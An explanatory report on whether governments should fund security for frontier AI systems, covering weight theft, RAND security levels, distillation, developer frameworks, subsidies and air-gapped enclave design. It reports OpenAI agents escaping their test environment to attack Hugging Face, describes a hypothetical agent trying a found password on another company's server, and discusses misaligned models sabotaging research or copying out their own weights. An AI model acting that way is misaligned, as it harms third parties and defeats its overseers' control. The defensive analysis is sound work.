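# Public investment in the security of frontier AI systems: hardening, sandboxing, monitoring and incident response

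## What needs protecting, and from whom

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the computers, software and data its developer uses to train and run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers of these systems. Securing such a system means keeping out thieves, spies and saboteurs. Now that developers let AI models operate computers on their own, it also means keeping the models off machines they have no permission to use. Whether governments should pay for part of this work depends on what needs guarding and against whom.

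### The assets

A developer's most valuable single asset is the file holding its model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well and that encode what it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that supplied much of this field's vocabulary, concentrates on the weights for two reasons. The first is that they are the end product of everything expensive in AI. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for training. He needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second reason is that weights are easier to guard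 than most secrets, because the file runs to terabytes and most work with a model does not require anyone to read all of it.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once. A stolen insight is of little use without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every model he builds afterwards. For example, someone who stole the method of training models on human ratings of their answers before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage in each model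 he went on to train. People can also pass on an insight in conversation, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up separate security levels for insights.

Training data and code also need protection, and not only to keep them secret. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the larger worry is tampering. Someone who slips material into the data may plant a hidden flaw in the finished model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a model's inputs among the critical assets, alongside the models, the research and software behind them, and the outputs, from which a rival could learn. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft aims to protect the assets' confidentiality, integrity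 and availability, which means preventing attackers from reading them, altering them or putting them out of use.

The computers on which AI agents run also need protecting. An agent is a model that can use tools to write and execute code, open files and use a network over many steps without a person approving each one. The computers it works on may store passwords and have connections to other systems, sometimes including those that store the weights. An agent can also use these computers to do damage.

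### Why a stolen copy is so damaging

Customers of a commercial model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where filters can check both requests and answers, and staff can close accounts. These safeguards no longer apply once someone else has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, compares a stolen model to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on examples they choose, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Nobody monitors what they do with it. A thief also has no reputation or licence to lose, unlike a legitimate developer.

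The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. Hosting sites can remove the file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved it can keep it and share it. When a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can fix the flaw for every user at once, but it cannot fix stolen copies.

The damage from a stolen model is at least limited in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap persists, a stolen model will stay ahead of what anyone can download for about a year. It could still do serious harm in that time, because defenders are least ready for a new capability in its first months. But the case for guarding a particular set of weights weakens as the model ages. RAND says that securing individual copies of a model has no value if its developer publishes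 the weights.

### Two directions of failure

The most familiar kind of security failure is a break-in. In late July 2026, three researchers at the Indian firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI through a flaw in the third-party software behind its community forum. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, they gained access to the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to internal email. The researchers were seeking a bug bounty, a payment that companies offer to outsiders who find and report flaws. The team needed less than three days with Anthropic's Claude models, and one of the researchers estimated that the job would have taken him two to three months alone.

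An insider starts with access that an outsider has to gain. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is not a conviction, but it illustrates why the assets need different defences. A microphone is useless for copying terabytes of weights but quite good at picking up an insight discussed in a meeting.

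The threat can also come from inside, when an agent that the developer itself started does something nobody authorised. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes OpenAI agents leaving their test environment and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defences that keep intruders out may do little to stop a program that is already inside.

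The defences still overlap. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. They judge that protection against hostile states covers a substantial part of this danger, but their current draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Funding protection against one threat may therefore not provide protection against the other. The two threats can also combine, because an outsider may compromise an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads.

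### Four kinds of measure

Hardening means removing or narrowing the ways into a system before an attack. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act without reaching anything outside it. Monitoring means recording and examining activity so that staff notice a theft, an intrusion or an unauthorised action by an agent. Incident response means preparing for a security failure, then detecting, analysing and containing it, and recovering from it.

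Suppose a developer sets an agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and tries it on another company's server. Hardening should have removed the password weeks earlier, but the engineer who cleared stray passwords off the test machines missed this one. The sandbox blocks the attempt because it has no route to the internet. If the sandbox has a gap, a monitoring log records the connection, and a program or a person raises the alarm within seconds or minutes. Incident response follows. Staff stop the agent, cancel the password, find out what else the agent touched and warn the other company. The sequence is much the same against a human thief with a stolen login, except that limits on outgoing data replace the sandbox.

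### How capable an attacker

How much security a developer needs depends on who might attack. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level for each (SL1 to SL5), at which a system should probably stop attacks of that class.

| Step | Attackers at this operational capacity (OC) | Rough resources for one operation | What the matching security level (SL) should achieve |
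| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs: hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited professional skill; several days; up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: lone professionals, and capable groups making a low-priority effort | One broadly capable person with tools of their own; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks |
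| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Insiders have less money and skill but real access | Likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills; a year; up to $10 million; state resources | Likely stops most standard state operations |
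| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts; years of work; up to $1 billion; access that the state has built up over decades | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

Thiergart and colleagues design for the attackers in the fifth row and describe them in the same terms: about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. That is a thousand times the budget in the third row. The dollar figures probably make defense look easier than it is, because RAND points out that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so an additional operation costs them far less than its full price. Fourth-row operations are also fairly routine. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of them a year, while only a handful of operations get fifth-row priority.

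The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND generally added a defence at the lowest level where the attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system would much hinder an operation in the top class. RAND itself thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

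A security budget has to cover every area in the scheme, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if its staff can be bribed. The scheme describes what each level requires, but it does not say which level a given model needs. That depends on a judgement about how dangerous the model would be if someone else obtained it.

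### Defence of AI and defence against AI

A budget line for "AI security" may pay to protect AI developers' own systems, or to protect hospitals, banks, power grids and everyone else from attackers who use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the second kind of protection as societal resilience. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers do not manufacture dangerous sequences, and keeping offline backups, so that an organisation can recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack without paying a ransom. These measures may be excellent uses of money, but they do not make model weights harder to steal.

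The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. Neither figure measures spending on protecting frontier models.

Some work serves both purposes. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a project, TRACTOR, to translate software from the programming language C into Rust, which rules out a common family of memory errors. An AI developer's servers could benefit as much as a hospital's. The two problems are also linked, because a stolen frontier model would strengthen the attackers everyone else has to defend against. One reasonable way to classify a proposal is by whose computers it would make harder to misuse if it succeeded.

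### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case seems to have surfaced since. In late October 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had carried out most of the important intrusions so far, including one into Anthropic's workplace chat system, Slack. Apart from theft, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

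The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. However, terabytes of data are hard to move without being detected. People outside the companies and intelligence agencies cannot really tell whether the defences have held, nobody has tried hard enough, or somebody has succeeded without being noticed.

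Would-be thieves may also have a cheaper option. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Just Security calls this a well-established and often legitimate technique, but some companies use it on rivals' models without permission. Anthropic's first disclosure, in February 2026, concerned three Chinese laboratories and more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The same article covers later allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but cautions that no public technical evidence supports them. In November, OpenAI warned that a distilled copy may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento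 interno de sus modelos* (2026).

The harm resembles that of a theft, although no one takes the weights. The copier gets an imitation of the model and has to pay for the training run. Securing the weights does not prevent this kind of copying, so the developer has to rely on detecting fraudulent accounts and limiting how much of the model's reasoning its answers reveal.

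## Whether developers fall short, and whether the state should pay

Distillation is on RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA said six China-based firms had used it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can lose much of a model's value without losing the weights, so assessing how far a developer falls short requires checking its defences against the whole list.

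### Measuring the gap

The assessor starts by listing the assets and every place the developer uses them. RAND counts five such places for the weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the online service for customers, and machines run by another organisation. A thief can use a copy from any of them, so the least guarded one matters most.

The next decision is which attacker to stop, which also sets the security level to aim for. The assessor then goes through the 38 methods, or attack vectors, in nine categories.

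| Category | Vectors | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated; using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee; cracking a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption; a deliberate backdoor in a product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | A wrong setting; a less secure copy of the weights |
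| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation; a prompt that causes the server to run code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading the signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code from outside suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, and a few are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Insiders have succeeded too. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

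The assessor can use RAND's feasibility scores to decide which methods matter for the chosen attacker, but the scores need adjusting because each describes a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. They overstate the risk to a developer with better defences and understate it for one that faces many attempts. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for any attacker below the state-level classes. A developer that aims only for SL3 can leave those eight undefended if it records that decision.

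Finally, the assessor compares the developer with the benchmark for the chosen level, which is RAND's list of minimum measures for that level and everything below it. Part of the record for an imaginary developer aiming at SL3 might look like this:

| Route to the model | What SL3 calls for | What the assessor finds | Basis for the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten copies | Central storage on dedicated machines | Two old copies on a research cluster | The assessor's own search |
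| Bribed or disgruntled staff | An insider threat programme and tight limits on access | A programme exists, but 300 people can reach the weights | The company's access list |
| Break-in at a data centre | Staged break-ins to test the building | No test in the past two years | The company's word |
| Distillation | A limit on queries from any one account | A limit exists, but one customer can open many accounts | A test by outside hackers |

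The distillation entry meets the benchmark but still leaves a gap, because the copiers Anthropic exposed used thousands of accounts. The access list is harder to judge because some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unfeasible. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard, so a missing measure is a reason to ask the developer how else it meets the same aim. For the gaps that remain, RAND advises finishing the lower levels first but starting early on anything that takes years to build.

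### What developers had promised by December 2025

Outsiders can rarely fill in a record like this for a frontier developer. They mostly have documents, and it matters whether a document contains a promise, the company's own account of what it has done, or independent findings.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the documents in which twelve companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). The criteria fell into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which includes protection against theft) and governing the process. Two researchers divided the first scoring between them, and two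 more checked the results for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. One that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores for five leading developers were:

| Developer | Overall | Risk treatment | What it had written about security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | Detailed measures for its second tier of safeguards (ASL-2), but only general outcomes for the stricter ASL-3 |
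| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | Detailed measures for models of "High" capability, but not for "Critical" ones |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | Security outcomes for each level of capability, with few concrete measures |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | RAND security levels matched to model capabilities, with reasons |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | A statement that it had "appropriate information security standards", without detail |

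The overall figures are a poor guide to security. Amazon scored only 18% overall but got the top mark, 74%, for describing its security measures. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40% on that item, Meta 10% and xAI zero. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not how secure they were, so a well-protected company that publishes little would do badly. A company can also fail to do what it has written. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests.

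Companies can also score well for a clear promise whether or not it is sufficient. Google DeepMind did well, at 75%, on stating how much security each capability calls for. But Nevo, the first author of the RAND report on weights, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an early 2025 version of DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo is harsher about OpenAI, finding no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Stelling and colleagues did find detailed measures for OpenAI's High tier, but they gave the company just 10% for saying how much security would be enough.

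Outside verification was the weakest part. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for having others verify their security, and each scored 25% for it. Anthropic planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required audits for High models but gave no detail for Critical ones.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. According to its *responsible scaling policy v3*, the original approach was to add stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. By its own account, Anthropic did this in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new protections for the weights, starting with the Claude Opus 4 model.

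Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, with provisions for external review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. This is a real step towards an outside check, although Anthropic still selects the reviewers. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic both makes the safety argument and judges it. His complaint seems relevant to security as well, since the security goals are now in a roadmap that the company can rewrite.

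In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI called safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports on its current practice and describes cutting its research clusters off from the internet and using its own strongest models to look for a way out. A company advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review its decisions. OpenAI has therefore done more than make promises, but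 these steps don't amount to an outside check, and they mostly concern agents escaping rather than thieves breaking in.

The December 2025 scores are the most recent independent comparison for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google also reported tightening security in 2025, when one of its Gemini models approached a threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

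This evidence suggests that developers' promises have gaps and that independent reviewers have verified little, but it doesn't show which security level any developer has reached. The shortfall is clearer at the highest security level. Nevo, writing after the 2024 RAND report, stated that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

### Why a company might buy too little

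Many companies have poor security, and the state usually leaves them to pay for it, so a shortfall among AI developers doesn't by itself justify public spending. The argument for an exception rests on three claims about frontier AI.

One reason developers may invest too little in security is that they bear only part of the loss when it fails. Economists call the rest an externality, a loss that falls on people outside the decision. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. The existence of such harms is hard to dispute, but their size is open to dispute. As Mitch and colleagues point out, there is little precedent for a private AI company's security failure causing great harm to society, whereas the dangers of nuclear power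 are familiar. Someone who expects stolen models to cause modest harm can accept the externality argument and still see no need for public funding.

Another claim is that a developer that adopts strict security alone will fall behind its rivals, because security takes staff, computing power and time. Mitch and colleagues add that developers have even less reason to invest if they think their peers aren't investing, and cite former employees who described a lax attitude to security. The companies' own policies offer some support for the claim. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous models without them. Its July 2026 policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

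OpenAI, however, adopted new monitoring without waiting for every rival to do the same, even though the monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. It did so only after its agents had attacked another company, which suggests that developers will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage once a failure has become public.

The last claim is that only governments can provide some defences. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's examples are intelligence about planned thefts, anti-tampering technology that the US government has been reluctant to share, and practice attacks using secret zero-days. In early 2025, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people, whose answers pointed to similar needs, including government vetting of staff. Developers can't buy most of these, so a cash subsidy wouldn't help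 them much. The state would have to provide them itself, and the public would pay for the salaries and equipment of the agencies involved.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when public money would make a difference. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $100 billion, including the developer's loss.

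The measure lowers the chance of theft by three percentage points. For the developer, this is worth 0.03 × $10 billion, or $0.3 billion a year. That is less than the price, so the developer doesn't buy it, even though the measure is worth more than its price to society: 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion a year.

Now suppose that a theft would cost the developer $40 billion, while the loss to society is still $100 billion. The measure is then worth $1.2 billion a year to the developer, which would buy it without a subsidy. With a subsidy, taxpayers would pay for it instead, and security would be no better. A subsidy's additionality is the security it buys beyond what the company would have paid for anyway.

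| Per year | Developer's own loss is $10 billion | Developer's own loss is $40 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to the developer | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's net result without help | –$0.7 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| Benefit to society | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| What a subsidy adds | The measure, for a little over $0.7 billion | Nothing |

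A developer will buy a security measure if the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, multiplied by the developer's own loss from a theft, exceeds the measure's yearly cost. If the measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance by three percentage points, the developer breaks even at a loss of about $33 billion. A developer that would lose only $10 billion would refuse to pay $1 billion even to eliminate the risk, because avoiding a 5% chance of that loss is worth only $0.5 billion a year. Society needs a much smaller reduction in risk to justify the same price, and gains from any measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than one percentage point.

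Officials can't observe any of these numbers except the price. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a theft, and a developer applying for a subsidy has an incentive to understate its own loss. A gap record gives officials firmer evidence. If the company has already promised the measure in writing or budgeted for it, a subsidy probably adds little. The case for a subsidy is stronger if the measure is missing and the company has rejected it as too expensive.

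Competition can deter a developer from buying a security measure that would otherwise pay for itself. Suppose the measure would slow the developer with $40 billion at stake enough that it lost $0.5 billion a year in business to rivals. Its gain of $0.2 billion would become a loss of $0.3 billion, so it would decline. If all its rivals had to adopt the same measure, customers would have no reason to move and the developer would buy it. A rule that binds everyone would fix this kind of shortfall, and a subsidy would be an expensive substitute. The rule wouldn't bind rivals abroad, however, so the developer could still lose business to them.

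### Who should pay

The largest developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so they can afford a measure costing $1 billion. Mitch and colleagues give the developers' resources and expertise as one argument against government help. In the worked example, however, the developer rejects the measure because it would lose money on it, however rich it is. Developers' wealth is a good reason to make them pay, but it doesn't ensure that they will do so voluntarily. Their wealth also has limits, since Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars, which might match a year's revenue.

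Making developers pay would require regulation or liability, and both look cheaper for taxpayers than a subsidy. The US government already mandates security standards for nuclear plants, electricity and health care. Mitch and colleagues compared several arrangements for AI and judged that mandatory government standards would bring the most security and the widest compliance, at the highest cost to industry. They judged that voluntary cooperation would burden nobody but would bring the least security and compliance. They also warn that strict rules could shut out smaller companies and help competitors in countries such as China.

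Mandatory rules have a mixed record against the strongest attackers. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors don't reliably keep foreign states out. Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. California's SB-53 law provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The maximum fine is a thousandth of the yearly cost of the measure in the example. Regulators also can't usefully require equipment that nobody has built yet.

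Liability would make the developer pay for the harm that others suffer. If the developer in the example had to cover the full $100 billion, the measure would be worth $3 billion a year to it, and it would buy it. But a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion could lose at most $20 billion, so it would value the measure at $0.6 billion a year and decline. Victims would also have to prove that a stolen model caused their losses, perhaps years later and in another country. Liability probably works better as a supplement for the largest developers than as the main tool.

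Subsidies can also make security worse. A company that expects the state to pay for a measure next year has a reason to delay it (moral hazard). Paying to close gaps also gives the most money to the companies that neglected security the longest. The state can reduce these problems by making developers meet a minimum standard at their own expense, paying only part of the cost above it, and counting only gaps that existed before it announced the programme. Even so, these are strong objections to subsidising ordinary measures such as updating software or limiting access, which developers can and should pay for themselves. They are much weaker objections to funding research on defences that don't exist yet, or practice attacks that only an intelligence agency can run.

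### What the state would get in return

A government that pays for security will want some say in how developers use it. Nevo proposes that the state own the SL5 data centres and operate them through partnerships like those that run the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with access only for vetted people. If the strongest models could run safely only there, the state would have considerable power over who used them and for what. Developers might also face pressure over hiring. Mint reports that an American advocacy group is already calling for closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies.

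Nevo replies that the state should build the tools without requiring anyone to use them, so that strong protection is ready if it becomes necessary. He calls this "optionality". This is less threatening than compulsory state hosting, but it doesn't settle who decides when the protection is necessary. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, but it also warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Involving the home government in the defences makes sense only if people trust it not to misuse its position.

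The money might also buy protection that fails. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could hold off the most capable states, and the severe breaches at US intelligence agencies lend that view some support. Others thought SL3 would be enough. If either group is right, most of the money spent on SL5 would be wasted.

In RAND's favour, its SL5 benchmark leaves out any measure that needed novel research or was not known to be feasible, so SL5 looks more like an expensive engineering project than a scientific gamble. There was overwhelming agreement on using hardware that protects the weights while the model runs, a step that would be valuable well short of SL5.

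The uncertainty is a reason to spend in stages. Nevo suggests a feasibility study first, then small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train new ones, and only then full-scale construction. The early steps would cost a small fraction of the total and would show whether the pessimists are right. They would also take time, and a government that waited for proof of danger might then be years away from a working facility.

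Success would slow research. The measures at SL4 and SL5 were the most controversial among RAND's experts because they would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND thinks developers can reduce this harm by giving researchers narrow software interfaces that let them work with a model without being able to copy it. That would help most people who only need to run experiments, but probably not those who need to examine the weights directly.

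Outside scrutiny might suffer more. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve companies only because each had published its framework, and even then they couldn't see what the companies did in practice. The more a developer hides to protect itself from spies, the less the public can tell whether its security is good and its models are safe. Independent inspectors with security clearance could provide some of the missing scrutiny, and a state that pays for the secrecy could make their access a condition of funding.

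## Hardening the buildings, networks and chips that hold the weights

A developer can do a good deal of hardening with ordinary tools and its own money, before anyone designs special buildings or chips. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 safeguards against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It thinks a developer could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months, but protection against the most capable states takes much longer.

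### Steps available now

The cheapest step is probably to delete spare copies of the weights. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Backups and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) also count as copies. Once a developer has found every copy, it can keep the few it needs on dedicated, encrypted storage.

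It can then let fewer people read the file. Most staff only need the model's answers, so a narrow interface with no command for copying the weights is enough for them. Nevo recommends hardening every such interface, including the ones for insiders, against copying and against changes by one person acting alone.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need a wider interface, which is harder to make safe. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix with 10,000 columns. Someone who can read the exact numbers going into and coming out of that layer can calculate the whole matrix from 10,000 independent examples. So besides keeping the interface from displaying the weights, the developer has to limit how many readings anyone can take.

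Software updates close flaws that attackers already know about, and code signing helps against other attacks. A reviewer approves a program and signs it digitally with a secret key, and the machines that hold the weights run only programs with a valid signature. This prevents an intruder from running his own tools on those machines. He can still misuse approved programs, and if he steals the signing key he can approve any program, so the key should be kept in a separate hardware device that takes two people to operate.

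Standards bodies have begun to set out such measures for AI data centres. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the European body ETSI forbids remote logins to root accounts, which control everything on a machine. It also calls on platforms to isolate customers who share chips and to keep logs that nobody can alter. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, looks for security gaps in AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. These are voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors.

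Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Her estimate, now well over a year old, was based on her own dealings with the companies. If it was roughly right, most of them had not yet finished ordinary hardening.

### The isolated network

The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is the most detailed public design for the top level. It covers only measures that a developer must start years ahead, such as construction and chip design, and leaves most other controls to existing government baselines. The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue, adding instructions and settings to controls that many organisations already use. It is mainly for a developer whose models do much of its AI research, a use that needs no outside customers.

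The protected network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including city offices, if encrypted lines join them. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller, separately guarded networks for the machines that need the weights to train, run or fine-tune the model or to examine its internals. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility.

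For example, a researcher might ask the model, which runs inside the enclave, for a way to speed up training. The model writes a test program, and the program's text leaves the enclave for the wider network, where a confined machine with few privileges runs it on a smaller model. No human has to review the program at this stage, so research can move quickly. If the idea works and the team wants to use it on the main model, the code has to pass testing and get a signature before it enters the enclave.

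Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. This removes one of the easiest ways for an intruder or a dishonest employee to copy the weights. Many researchers work by changing a line of code and looking at the result, so this may be the rule they notice most.

Even with an air gap, the developer must bring in training data, software and equipment from outside, and any of them may carry an attack. Under the draft, all outside data therefore goes to a separate staging area, where automatic filters screen for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions to the model. People review some or all of what the filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available filters aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Suppliers and staff need separate checks.

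Lines between sites need two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. If a spy agency had a 1% chance of having a secret way into each device, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.01% chance of getting through both. A shared component, or a flaw in an encryption method that both devices use, would make the pair weaker than that. The draft requires both devices to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment. The US government and its contractors can buy a higher grade, NSA Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 needs it.

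### The limit on outgoing data

The most distinctive part of the design is a physical cap on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. A hardware device at the boundary limits how many bits per second can pass, regardless of what software runs on either side. Because the weights are so large, a low enough cap would make them take months to copy out, even if every alarm failed.

The time needed to transfer the weights out is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

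A thief could cut each of these times to a quarter by first compressing the file to a quarter of its size, though the copy might work less well. Some developers already store their models compactly. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte each.

| Outbound limit | One trillion parameters at one byte each | The same model at a quarter of the size | Kimi K3 |
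| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 130 days |
| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days | 17 hours | 4.1 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 31 hours |

The middle row shows the difficulty with serving the public. Suppose a service sends its customers a million tokens a second at four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second. A cap high enough for the service to run would also let a thief send out the weights in about three days. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. Hiding the weights in a tenth of the traffic would take about 29 days.

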